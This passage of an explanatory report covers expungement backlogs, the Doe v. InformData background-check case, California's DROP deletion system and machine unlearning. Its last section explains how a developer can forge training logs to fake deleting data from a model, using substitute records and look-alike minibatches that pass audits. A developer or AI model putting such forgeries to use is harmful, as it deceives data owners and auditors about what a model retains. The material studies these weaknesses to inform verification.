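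The same study found that about 90% of people had at least one false negative, a real charge that the private check missed. If background checks routinely miss records that nobody has sealed, a blank report is weak evidence that a sealed record is gone. Some of the checks in Chien's study may also have been clean only because the company missed the record. Her before-and-after comparison partly corrects for this, since the company presumably missed records at a similar rate in both periods.

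### Years of waiting for the state

Some states took years to clear the records their laws covered. Utah passed its law in 2019 and paused new automatic clearances in 2024 while it worked through a backlog. Connecticut passed its law in 2021, but by March 2024 only about 13,600 of an expected 80,000 residents had benefited. Officials blamed outdated technology and unresolved legal questions, and the state hired a contractor that autumn. Ingram (2026), in *After delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog*, reported in July that the state had erased the records of all 170,000 eligible people.

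New Jersey ordered an automated system in 2019. In October 2026, the R Street Institute published a commentary, *New Jersey Promised a Clean Slate Seven Years Ago*, whose full title adds that the state "can finally deliver". Delaware passed its law in 2021 and hopes to automate the expungement of more than a million cases (Durán, 2026, *Over 64,000 cleared in first batch of automated Clean Slate cases*). The state cleared its first batch only in June 2026, after what *Delaware's new automated system clears thousands of backlogged Clean Slate cases* (Bouthier, 2026) describes as better coordination between the departments that keep the records. By October it had expunged close to 280,000 low-level crimes (Hill, 2026, *Delaware accelerates criminal expungements but some don't know if records are cleared*).

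As Hill's title suggests, people don't always hear that their records have been erased. Baber (2026), in *CT erased 170,000 criminal records. Most of those people don't know it*, argues that a law that clears a record without telling the person is "only half done". Someone who doesn't know may keep disclosing the old conviction to employers or never apply for the job.

How well Connecticut clears records also depends heavily on the kind of record. Its rule for acquittals and dismissals had been in force for more than a decade when Chien measured it, and only 1.3% of checks violated it. The state's newer law, which covers convictions, took until 2026 to carry out. Chien's two-thirds figure is therefore weak evidence of how well states clear convictions.

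During a delay, a person has little legal recourse. A screening company that reports the case is repeating information in the court's public file. In 1989 a federal court in New York found that a company had acted responsibly when it reported a vacated record, because the docket had not been updated. Chien doubts that courts would now hold a company liable for reporting a record that a state should have sealed but had not. Suing the state is no easier, since its agencies often have immunity. A deletion list like Pennsylvania's LifeCycle File cannot help either, because it includes only cases the courts have already cleared.

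### Why an outsider could do the audit

Chien could check any background check against the legislature's published rule and identify the records that should have been absent, without seeing the sealed files. Edmonds and colleagues could not do this because they were studying expungement by petition. A judge decides each petition separately, and nothing in a background check shows whether a conviction it lists has been expunged. The researchers had to ask the people themselves, and nearly half did not know. Someone auditing an AI model usually has no public rule to apply either, and has to be told what knowledge was supposed to be removed.

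Even when the rule is public, the method can catch a record that appears in a report but cannot show that a company has deleted one that doesn't, because the company may still hold the record and have left it out. It also cannot detect when a state has hidden too much. Most of the software that applies the statutes isn't public, and Chien knew of no state website with enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the state's decisions. When her test and the state's software disagree about a messy record, she cannot always tell which is right.

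A state could run the same audit with better data, since it has records of the unpaid restitution and pending charges that a background check leaves out. Chien recommends that states do so regularly and publish the results. More than half of states already audit their criminal record repositories in some way, but these audits don't necessarily include checking whether eligible records are gone. Pennsylvania's law, for instance, requires a yearly audit of the plans and procedures for automatic clearing, but not of the clearances themselves. In Colorado, people can check directly whether the state has sealed their case by entering their details on a website.

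Because a state's sealing rule is public, screening companies could apply it too. Chien suggests that they could filter out the records it covers, just as they already leave out old non-convictions. This would catch old copies from data brokers as well as cases the courts had failed to seal. But a state may not be able to require this, since the Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides many state rules on subjects it already covers. Companies would also face the same missing and misspelled outcomes that have caused the courts' own software to fail.

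## Doe v. InformData and the problem of proving that a record is gone

When a screening company checks an old copy of an expunged conviction against the court's public files, it finds nothing. In March 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ruled in *Doe v. InformData* that a company had not reported inaccurately by listing expunged convictions, partly because no public record showed the expungement. The plaintiff has appealed to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

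### A pardon, an expungement and a background check

The plaintiff, called John Doe in the appeal, had Delaware convictions that were more than ten years old. The governor pardoned him for all of them in May 2020, and a court granted his petition for expungement in March 2021. Doe alleges that years later InformData sold Turn Technologies a report that still listed the convictions, and that Turn resold it to an employer considering him for a job. *Background Check's Reporting Expunged Conviction Isn't Defamation or Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judge's opinion at length.

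The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which supports Doe in the appeal, quotes his complaint that InformData's information was "incomplete and outdated" and probably predated the expungement. According to Doe, a quick look at the public court records would have shown none of the convictions in the report. If he is right, InformData obtained the records while they were public and did not check them again before selling the report.

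Judge Rossie Alston dismissed the suit at an early stage, when he had to assume that Doe's factual claims were true. Nobody has yet established where InformData got the records or what it did to check them. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December 2026.

### Accuracy and disputes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

To win under the Act's accuracy rule, a person must show that a report contained inaccurate information, that the company did not follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", and that this caused harm. The Fourth Circuit has held that even a literally true statement counts as inaccurate if the company presents it in a way that creates a misleading impression.

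An error alone does not make a company liable. The law firm Foley's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely on Official* describes a June 2026 decision about a man whose background report wrongly listed his twin brother's speeding ticket. The appeals court found no violation because the company had relied on an official court website that treated the brothers as one person. To decide what is reasonable, courts weigh the harm an error could do against the burden of preventing it, and they usually leave the question for trial.

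Once a person disputes an item, a separate rule requires the company to investigate and delete anything that it finds inaccurate or incomplete or that "cannot be verified". The company must also keep a deleted item from reappearing, even if a vendor supplies it again. Because the company has to find support for keeping the item, the person does not have to prove that it is wrong.

The two rules can lead to different results in the same case. *Judge revives FCRA claim over false tenant screening report* (Berkman, 2026) describes a tenant who was repeatedly denied subsidized housing because a report listed murder convictions that a Michigan court had overturned. The judge ruled for the credit bureau on its original procedures but let the claim about its later investigation go forward. A job applicant who wins a dispute may still lose the job, because an employer who has read about an old conviction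 can't easily disregard it after the screening company sends a correction.

### The judge's reasoning

Alston rejected Doe's claim under the accuracy rule. His argument had five main premises:

1. A company violates the rule only if its report is inaccurate, and the Fourth Circuit looks for an inaccuracy that is "objectively and readily verifiable".
2. The Act allows companies to report convictions indefinitely.
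3. Federal law decides what counts as a conviction, and an expunged conviction still counts. Even if it did not, an old file about it would be among the "records of convictions of crimes" that the Act allows companies to report.
4. Leaving out the expungement did not make the report inaccurate. Doe himself had said that no public record of the expungement existed, so InformData could not have verified it.
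5. Screening companies are not "tribunals" and do not have to decide the kinds of disputes that courts decide.

Alston found no inaccuracy, so he never considered whether InformData's procedures were reasonable. He dismissed Doe's defamation claim for a similar reason, since Doe had been convicted, and he quoted an earlier ruling that expungement "does not and cannot undo historical facts".

The second and third premises seem irrelevant to whether this report was accurate. They come from a part of the Act that limits how long companies may report old information. NCLC points out that this part forbids reporting an eviction case more than seven years old even if every detail is correct. A record's accuracy is therefore separate from its age, so a report of a conviction can be misleading even though the Act allows companies to report convictions of any age.

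The precedents for the third premise also differ from Doe's case. The Supreme Court decision concerned a law on who may own a gun, which Congress later amended so that an expunged conviction generally does not count. In a Seventh Circuit case about a rental applicant, a court had dismissed the applicant's charge after a period of supervision, but the record was still public. Alston also said he was joining Judge Gallagher's decision in *Bugoni v. Employment Background Investigations, Inc* (2022). Gallagher had described the plaintiff's conviction as "now-expunged", but NCLC says a court had apparently only set it aside, without removing it from public view.

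Another case in Georgia involved a 2003 conviction that a court expunged in 2019. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Magistrate Judge Recommends No FCRA Liability for Accurately Reporting a Publicly Available* (2024) reports that the magistrate judge thought a company may list such a conviction if it also lists the expungement. The district court adopted the recommendation, but its ruling was vacated in September 2025.

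The test in the first premise comes from *Roberts v. Carter-Young*, a 2025 decision that left consumers fairly free to sue. According to Eng and Loomba (2025), in *4th Circ. 'Actionable Inaccuracy' Finding Deepens FCRA Split*, the Fourth Circuit refused to exclude claims based on legal rather than factual errors. The case concerned businesses that supply information to reporting companies, and their duties fall under another section of the Act. But lower courts have since used the decision's wording to dismiss claims against the reporting companies themselves. Public Citizen, a consumer group, represents a couple who lost a case against Experian on this ground and have also appealed to the Fourth Circuit.

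### Verifying the conviction or the expungement

Alston's fourth premise matters most for anyone whose record is gone. He asked whether InformData could verify the expungement, while NCLC asks whether it could verify the conviction. InformData could verify neither, because Delaware had removed the file.

NCLC argues that a company should not report a record it cannot find. To show what follows from Alston's approach, it imagines a person whose report lists a felony although no court ever convicted them. If the lack of a court record does not count against the report, it is hard to see how that person could prove the company wrong.

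This reply is persuasive because a company can act on it without knowing why a file is missing. The court may have expunged the conviction, or the company's copy may have been wrong from the start. In either case, the company has no current source for what it is selling. Doe himself asked for more, arguing that InformData should have "indicate[d]" that the records were expunged and pardoned. Alston could answer that the company had no access to that information, but a company doesn't need it to leave out whatever it cannot find at the courthouse.

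One weakness in this reply is that the words "cannot be verified" come from the dispute rule, which requires a company to delete an item only after someone has challenged it. Under the accuracy rule, Doe still has to show that the original report was inaccurate. NCLC argues that it was, because a background check presents its contents as current public records, so including a record the public can no longer see is misleading. A federal court in Connecticut accepted a similar argument in 2019 about an erased conviction. But Alston found that Doe's complaint had not alleged that InformData described its records as current, and he refused to let Doe add the claim while opposing the motion to dismiss. The Fourth Circuit could therefore decide the appeal on how Doe wrote his complaint and say little about expungement.

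If the Fourth Circuit sends the case back for a judge or jury to consider InformData's procedures, InformData may have a harder time defending itself than the company that reported the twin's speeding ticket, which relied on an official source that was wrong. InformData allegedly used an old copy when the official source would have shown nothing.

In July, the Clean Slate Initiative (2026) posted a second brief supporting Doe, written with Community Legal Services and another group. It argues that companies should stop treating a record as public once a state has decided that it should not be. Otherwise, people would keep losing jobs over records the state had told them were cleared.

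### The proof that Delaware keeps

Delaware may have kept the evidence. The Delaware Code's *Expungement of Criminal Records* gives courts 60 days to remove an expunged record from their public files. They can give the record to the State Bureau of Identification or store it separately, out of public view. The court may also keep a nonpublic record of its expungement orders.

The state also verifies the removal. The Bureau notifies every court and police agency that holds records of the case, and each must confirm in writing that it has carried out the expungement. If a court ordered the expungement, the Bureau then confirms this to that court in writing. Someone in Delaware should therefore be able to establish what happened to Doe's records and when.

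An outsider cannot verify that a record has been expunged. If a screening company asks about an expunged case, the courts and police must reply that "there is no record". They would presumably give the same answer about someone who had never been arrested, and the law protects people partly by making the two answers identical. A public register of expungements would let companies verify them, but it would also reveal who once had a record.

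Doe has his own proof of the expungement, a written court order. The Delaware Superior Court's standard form, the *Expungement After Pardon Order*, identifies the petitioner and the cases it covers. A judge could verify the expungement from such a document in minutes, so whether it is "readily verifiable" depends on who is checking. But to correct a background check with the order, Doe would have to tell someone about the convictions, which Delaware law does not require him to disclose.

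Pennsylvania avoids much of this difficulty by sending its list of expunged cases to companies that already hold copies. Delaware's statute requires the Bureau to notify state agencies and federal law enforcement but does not mention private buyers.

### Federal enforcement from 2012 to 2025

Federal agencies had treated the reporting of expunged records as a problem that companies could prevent. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the employment screener HireRight had not taken reasonable steps to keep its records current, and that employers sometimes received reports that wrongly listed convictions as a result. The CFPB made a similar allegation in 2015 against General Information Services, another employment screener. In 2023 both agencies accused TransUnion's tenant-screening business of failing to keep sealed eviction cases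 out of its reports.

All three companies settled. The agencies could change how the companies worked, but these cases produced no court ruling on whether a report that includes an expunged conviction is inaccurate.

In January 2024, a CFPB opinion published in the Federal Register (2024) called reporting an expunged record "misleading and inaccurate" because "there is no longer any public record of the matter". Alston later relied on the same absence of a record to reach the opposite result. The CFPB suggested that companies report only newly gathered information or compare their stored data with updated sources. It also suggested using courts' lists of expunged cases, where available, to clean their databases.

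The opinion also increased what a company might have to pay, because the Act allows larger damages for wilful violations. The CFPB explained that a violation is wilful when it conflicts with "authoritative guidance" from the responsible agency, so a company that ignored expungements after January 2024 risked having its violations treated as wilful.

The CFPB withdrew the opinion along with 66 other documents in May 2025. According to WBK's *CFPB Withdraws Numerous Prior Guidance Documents*, the agency said some of its guidance had conflicted with the statutes or imposed burdens without the public comment process that binding rules require. It also planned to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would reduce the burden on companies.

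The withdrawal may not be permanent. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the CFPB was still reviewing which documents to keep. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. Its 2026 brief adds that the notice identified no specific error in the background-screening opinion, and that the Ninth Circuit has cited withdrawn CFPB guidance on how long companies may report old information. A judge may still find the agency's reasoning convincing, but the opinion was never binding law, and a company can now answer that the CFPB no longer supports it.

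### Who has to prove what

The court's public files contain nothing under any reading of the Act, so the result depends on who has to use them to prove something.

| Rule | What must be shown or done | Result when the public file is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule, as Alston applied it | Doe must point to an inaccuracy that the company could have verified | The company may report the conviction |
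| Accuracy rule, as the CFPB and NCLC read it | The company must have reasonable procedures to keep out records that the public can no longer obtain | The company should leave the conviction out |
| Dispute rule | The company must verify the conviction after the person disputes it | The company must delete the conviction |

Alston's approach has the odd consequence that the more thoroughly a state removes a record, the harder it becomes for the person to show that a surviving copy is out of date. If Delaware had left a public note that a court had expunged the convictions, InformData could have verified the expungement, and the fourth premise would not have helped InformData. Because the state removed everything, Doe had nothing public to point to.

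Putting the burden on the company also keeps some accurate records out of reports. Courts lose files and websites fail, so a company that leaves out every record it cannot find will sometimes omit a conviction that an employer was entitled to know about. NCLC's brief gives another example, a creditor that has lost its records, perhaps because it went out of business. Some of the people whose debts then disappear from their credit reports did owe the money.

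For expunged convictions, the company still seems the better party to carry the burden. It can look up a case before selling a report and charge the customer for the lookup, while the person often learns of the report only after losing the job. Leaving an expunged conviction out of a report also keeps it from the employer, as the state intended.

An AI developer can face the reverse problem if it erases both the data and the logs, then has to prove that it did not use that data in training. Delaware's procedure suggests that a developer could avoid this by keeping a confidential record of the removal, separate from the removed material. But such a record can settle a dispute only if someone outside the organization holding it has the power to examine it. In Delaware, a private party generally needs an order from the court that expunged a record before anyone may disclose its contents.

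## California's single deletion request to data brokers

John Doe had to sue InformData over one old copy of his convictions, and other companies may have other copies. California lets a resident send a single deletion request to every data broker registered with the state, a list of more than 660 companies by October 2026. The Delete Act, *Senate Bill No. 362* (2023), created this system. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) takes the requests through a website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP).

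Residents could use the platform from January 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *California gives residents new control over who profits from their personal data* (2026). The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, required brokers to start processing requests on August 1 and to check the platform at least once every 45 days from then on.

### From the website to the broker's database

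Suppose the woman from the invented shoplifting case lives in California. She first proves her residency to another state agency, which tells DROP only whether she passed. She then enters her name, birth date, zip code, email address and phone number. She can also add her phone's advertising ID or her car's identification number. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains that the platform immediately hashes these details into codes.

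A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, while a slightly different text gives an unrelated one. There is no practical way to calculate the text from the code.

CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations* sets out what a broker does next. It downloads the deletion lists that fit the data it holds, such as the list of hashed email addresses or the list of hashed phone numbers. It puts its own records into a standard form, so that "+1(987) 765-4321" becomes 9877654321, then hashes them with the same formula and looks for codes that appear on both sides. One list combines several details into a single code:

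$$k = h\big(h(\text{first name}) \,\Vert\, h(\text{last name}) \,\Vert\, h(\text{birth date}) \,\Vert\, h(\text{zip code})\big)$$

$h$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two codes end to end. A difference in any of the four details changes $k$ completely. If the broker has only the woman's old zip code, it will not find her with this list, although it still might with her email address or phone number.

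When a code matches, the broker has 45 days from receiving the request to delete the personal information it holds under that identifier, including inferences such as a guess about her income. The broker must also direct its contractors and service providers to delete what they hold. But the regulations also count it as deletion if the broker strips out whatever identifies her and keeps the rest, or merges her data into group statistics. The broker does not have to delete backup copies until someone restores them or uses them commercially.

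If the woman and her husband use the same phone number, the broker may match one code to two people. It must then stop selling data about both of them, but it does not have to delete either record.

Finally, the broker reports one of four results: "record deleted", "record opted out of sale", "record exempted" or "record not found". The woman can look up the result on the website. It can take 90 days to appear, since a broker may wait 45 days to collect a request and another 45 to process it.

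### Why the broker has to remember her

The Delete Act requires the broker to delete the woman's information again at least every 45 days, because a vendor's next delivery can bring deleted data back. It also forbids the broker from selling new information about her, with some exceptions.

To obey a deletion request, a broker has to recognize the woman who made it when she appears in a new file. If the broker had erased everything about her, including the request, it would not recognize her and would sell her data again. The regulations therefore require each broker to keep the "minimum personal information necessary" to continue honoring the request. Even a broker that found no record of her must keep her entry from the deletion list, which may be a code made from her phone number, and compare new data with it before selling.

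Hashing keeps that company from reading her number off the list. It also keeps a thief who steals the list from getting a ready-made directory of people who care about their privacy. It gives much less protection against someone willing to guess. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and every broker has the formula. If one computer made a million guesses per second, it could hash them all in under three hours and then look up the number behind every code. A deliberately slow formula would slow this attack, but it would also slow down honest brokers, which may have millions of records to hash.

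There are far too many possible email addresses and combinations of name and birth date for a broker to try them all. It could instead hash the details of people on the long lists it already owns. When it finds a match, it also learns that this person asked for deletion. No hash function can prevent this, because the broker has to know whose data to delete. The woman then depends on the law, which forbids brokers from selling the codes or using them for anything except carrying out the requests.

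### Court records and other exemptions

DROP probably will not remove the woman's arrest from a background check. The Delete Act does not treat a company as a data broker to the extent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers it, so the federal law still governs screening companies' reports. A screening company that also sells marketing data must register for that part of its business and tell CalPrivacy roughly what share of its data falls under other laws.

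Brokers outside the federal act can usually keep court records too. CalPrivacy lists public-record information as a common example of what a broker does not have to delete. This exemption makes sense because a judge or a statute decides who gets an expungement, while anyone in California can use DROP. Without the exemption, people could remove from brokers' files convictions that the state had chosen to keep public.

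That reason no longer applies once a court has expunged the case. But neither the statute's section on DROP nor the regulations mention expungement, so it is unclear whether a broker must delete a record that was public when the broker copied it but no longer is. A similar gap was central to the dispute in *Doe v. InformData*. DROP also has no field for an expungement order, so a broker that wanted to delete expunged records would need to learn about them from a court.

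The woman might not learn any of this from the reported results. A broker reports "exempted" only if it may keep everything it has on her. If it deletes her shopping history but keeps her arrest record, it reports "deleted". CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), an August draft, would make this explicit. She could therefore see "deleted" next to the name of a company that still sells her arrest record.

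A broker may also keep information the person gave it directly, and anything it reasonably needs for certain purposes. BCLP's *The Delete Act* lists security, fixing software errors and free speech as examples. *"Exempted" — Exempted Why?* (Tobin, 2026) says the law gives eight such purposes and refers to two further sections of exemptions, but that a person who sees "exempted" does not learn which exemption the broker relied on.

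### How many deletions brokers have reported

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* reports that more than 300,000 Californians had signed up when brokers' deletion duties began in August. CalPrivacy counted over 550,000 at the beginning of October. By then, 99% of users had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported more than 600,000 users in late November, averaging over 200 deletions each. That comes to at least 120 million deletions in under four months.

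Without DROP, a person would have had to find and write to hundreds of companies to get the same result, so DROP is a large improvement even if this figure is much too high. The figure does need some caution. Tobin (2026) points out in *What the Count Counts* that brokers report the numbers themselves, and that one "deletion" may cover a single field or a whole profile. Tobin writes for Sirveil, which has a privacy app to promote, but the regulations support him on both points. He suggests that CalPrivacy publish separate totals for each of the four results, which would at least show how often brokers claim an exemption.

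In The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), Colin Lecher and Mohamed Al Elew set up an outside test of deletion. They asked residents to use their legal right to see what large brokers held on them, and to ask again after the August deadline. Comparing the two answers could catch a broker that reported a deletion and then disclosed the same data, but not one that kept the data and left it out of its second answer.

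### Fines and scheduled audits

A broker that does not process deletions can owe $200 per request per day, according to Benesch's *The Era of Centralized Deletion Is Here* (2025). A broker that ignored requests from all 600,000 users would in theory owe $120 million a day.

A data broker that fails to register faces a fine of $200 a day in total, or $73,000 a year, plus fees and costs. According to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), the same daily fine applies to a registration containing false information, even if the mistake was innocent. A broker that stays off the registry to save money takes a risk, because the duty to delete applies to every data broker and CalPrivacy could impose the larger fines once it found the broker.

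Enforcement so far has mostly concerned registration. As of mid-September, CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* listed Delete Act decisions against six companies in 2026. One was SalesIntel, a Virginia company that advertised more than 200 million professional contacts, according to CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that SalesIntel agreed to honor DROP requests and to pay $36,400 for registering late, which is the fine for 182 days at $200 a day. Another company, LocateSmarter, had also allegedly demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. All six decisions were made by August 27, before a broker could have missed its first 45-day deadline, so none was for a failure to delete under DROP.

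Starting January 1, 2028, each broker must undergo an independent audit every three years. Under CalPrivacy's August draft, the first audits would cover the two years from August 2026, and reports would be due by November 1, 2028. The agency began formal rulemaking in November 2026 and is taking comments until January 6, so the details may change.

Under the draft, auditors would have to test the hashing, matching and deletion themselves, though they could use samples. They could not base a finding mainly on managers' statements or the existence of a written policy. The regulations already let a broker download the complete deletion list again for an audit, so an auditor can hash the broker's current records and compare them with the list to find people whose data should have been deleted. Pennsylvania's courts check the buyers of their data in much the same way.

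However, an auditor can search only the databases it knows about. The draft relies on an executive to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the auditor had access to every system it asked for. The broker also chooses the auditor, although the draft excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company or helped build its deletion system. The statute requires the broker to keep the audit report for six years and send it to CalPrivacy on written request. It does not require anyone to publish the report, so the woman may never learn what an audit found.

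### Copies beyond the registered brokers

Every registered broker receives the woman's request directly through DROP, so there is no need to trace who sold her data to whom or to rely on each company to pass the deletion on to the next. But this works only for companies on the registry. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, written with the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2025, combined five state registries into a database of more than 750 brokers and found widespread gaps in registration. Some of the missing companies may not have met a particular state's definition of a broker, but others may have ignored the law.

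Customers that are not brokers do not receive the request either. The Delete Act requires a broker to notify its contractors, but not the companies that have already bought the data. The LifeCycle File goes further here, because Pennsylvania's contracts also bind later holders of the data.

California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), does cover buyers when a person sends a request directly to a business. *The Copies Already Sold* (Tobin, 2026) explains that the business must notify the companies it sold the data to, unless this is impossible or takes "disproportionate effort". The person does not find out who those companies are, so they cannot check. Even if the woman found a buyer and wrote to it, the buyer could refuse for now, because the CCPA's right to delete covers only information that a business collected from her. *California Expands Privacy Protections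 by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (CalPrivacy, 2026) describes a new law that removes this limit from January 1, 2027. The new law also lets ordinary businesses keep a list of deleted people so that they can recognize them in data they buy later.

Some of the buyers train AI models. Brokers must state in their registration whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year. This could alert the woman that her data may have reached a model, but brokers do not have to name the developers. A developer that buys data only for training and does not sell personal information is not a data broker, so it does not receive her request.

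A broker may also have trained a model, for example to predict who will respond to an advertisement. The broker must delete the model's prediction about the woman, which is an inference stored under her identifier. The regulations do not mention the model itself, even if the broker trained it partly on her data. The August draft would have auditors check systems that hold "derived data such as inferences or profiles", but it does not mention trained models either. California law recognizes that an AI system can contain personal information, but DROP's matching procedure could not find that information in a model's weights, which have no phone number field to hash.

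## Training logs and forged proofs of unlearning

A model has no entry to delete, so a developer has to retrain it to remove the newspaper report's influence exactly. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation this takes by training on separate shards of the data. But they assumed the developer was honest, and the person who requests a deletion normally doesn't see any of the retraining. Other researchers have since studied what proof a developer could offer and how easily it could fake that proof.

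### Retraining one shard in ten

The method is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". Suppose a developer splits one million records into ten shards of 100,000 and trains a sub-model on each. The sub-models answer questions by majority vote. When someone asks to have a record removed, the developer retrains only the sub-model that used it, on the shard's remaining 99,999 records. This takes about a tenth as much computation as retraining everything.

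The developer can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into, say, five slices and adding them to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the sub-model before each addition. To remove a record in the fourth slice, the developer goes back to the copy saved before adding that slice and continues training without the record. This requires storage for all the copies.

The savings shrink when many people ask at once. With $S$ shards and $k$ requests that fall at random, the average number of sub-models to retrain is

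$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

With ten shards, ten deletion requests affect 6.5 sub-models on average, and thirty affect 9.6. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only with fewer than about three requests per shard. A company can save more time if it can predict who will ask, perhaps because one country has stricter privacy laws, and put those people's records in the same shards.

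In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points, probably because each sub-model had too little data to learn from. Starting every sub-model from a network already trained on other images cut that loss to about two points. But sharding cannot remove anything that network learned, because every sub-model starts from it.

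### What a training log can show

An outsider cannot tell from the votes whether the developer retrained a sub-model or left it alone, but could ask for the training log. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such a log could prove a deletion.

To keep the log, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, after each training step. It also notes which records the step used. Usually this is a minibatch, a small group of records whose effects the software averages. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next step with the listed records and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The log passes if, for every step $t$,

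$$\lVert w_t - g(w_{t-1}, B_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad B_t \cap F = \varnothing$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after step $t$, $g$ is the training rule, $B_t$ is the minibatch and $F$ is the forget set. The left-hand condition requires each step to be reproducible, with a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The right-hand condition requires that no step used a deleted record.

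Researchers first proposed these logs to settle who owns a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a whole plausible training history, but a developer faking a deletion already has the real history and needs to change only the steps that used the record. Thudi and colleagues compare the log to an album of photographs of a Lego castle being built. Someone who stole the castle would have to fake the whole album, but the builder would only have to repaint a few blocks in the pictures.

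### A forgery with one weight

The trick works even in a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $y = wx$. Its error on a record $(x, y)$ is $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. Training uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2 = (wx - y)\,x$$

Suppose $w = 1$ and the developer trains on the record $x = 2$, $y = 1$. The gradient is $(2 - 1) \times 2 = 2$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.8.

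The record's owner asks the developer to delete it. The developer leaves the weight at 0.8 and replaces the record in the log with $x = 1$, $y = -1$. The gradient for the substitute record is $(1 + 1) \times 1$, which is also 2. A verifier who repeats the step gets exactly 0.8 and accepts the log, although the developer removed nothing from the model.

Inspecting the weight doesn't help either, since 0.8 is the right result for both records. Thudi and colleagues conclude that some definitions of approximate unlearning are meaningless. If a definition requires only that training without the record could have produced the model's weights, a developer can sometimes meet it by doing nothing. They argue that a claim of unlearning is meaningful only if it is about the procedure the developer ran, and that someone outside the company must be able to audit that procedure.

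The forgery is harder to keep up over several steps. If the next step used the original record again, its gradient at $w = 0.8$ would be 1.2, while the substitute's would be 1.8. The developer would need a new substitute, such as $x = 1$, $y = -0.4$. If the model also had a constant, so that it predicted $wx + b$, the forgery would fail even at the first step, because the gradient for $b$ is the prediction error itself, which is 1 for the original record and 2 for the substitute when $b = 0$. A large model has billions of weights, and a perfect forgery has to match the gradient for all of them.

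However, a developer can settle for an approximate match and can choose whole minibatches. Thudi and colleagues' forging program draws many minibatches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original update. They also proved that a match within any fixed tolerance becomes almost certain as minibatches from the same source get larger, because the averages of two large samples from the same source tend to be close.

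### Two ways to fake a deletion

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to defeat two kinds of check. One repeats the training steps recorded in the log. The other uses images that the data owner planted before training, each with a small added pattern and a wrong label. A model trained on them tends to give the wrong label whenever an image contains the pattern, so the pattern should no longer have this effect after a real deletion.

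A developer can cheat by editing the old log. Wherever a minibatch contained a deleted record, the developer replaces that record with the most similar remaining one that has the same label, and recomputes that one step. The developer also changes the other checkpoints slightly to hide that the new log repeats the old weights. This is much faster than retraining. In most steps, a verifier who repeated the work would find a difference of less than 0.001.

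The other way is to retrain from scratch but choose the data dishonestly. Each time the random draw picks a deleted record, the developer uses the most similar remaining record instead. Every step in this log really happened, so it passes even if the check allows no error. The deleted records can still influence the model because they determine which remaining records the developer uses more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this brings the model close to a good fit for the full dataset, including the deleted records.

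They ran experiments on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. To see how much the model kept, they deleted 10% of the training data and measured how well the model still classified the deleted part. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where 100 is a perfect score.

| What the developer did | Score on the deleted images | Repeating the log | Planted-image test |
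|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the original model | 100 | No new log | Fails |
| Retrained honestly | 83.6 | Passes exactly | Passes |
| Retrained with look-alikes | 82.4 to 83.8 | Passes exactly | Passes |
| Edited the old log | 100 | Passes with a tolerance | Fails |

Editing the log removed none of what the model had learned from the deleted images, but the planted images exposed the edit. Retraining with look-alikes passed both checks, but a developer would gain little from it, because it took slightly longer than honest retraining and the resulting model did about as well on the deleted images as an honestly retrained one.

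The clearest exception was the handwritten digits. When the developer searched for minibatches with a similar effect instead of using the closest look-alike, the model scored 98.2 on the deleted digits, compared with 96.4 after honest retraining and 99.5 before any deletion. Zhang and colleagues also report a larger benefit when deletions were spread unevenly across categories, but those scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. Their experiments are therefore convincing evidence that a log can pass a check that allows a tolerance while the model keeps the data, but weaker evidence that a developer can pass both checks and still keep much of what it was supposed to remove.

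### How rare forged records are

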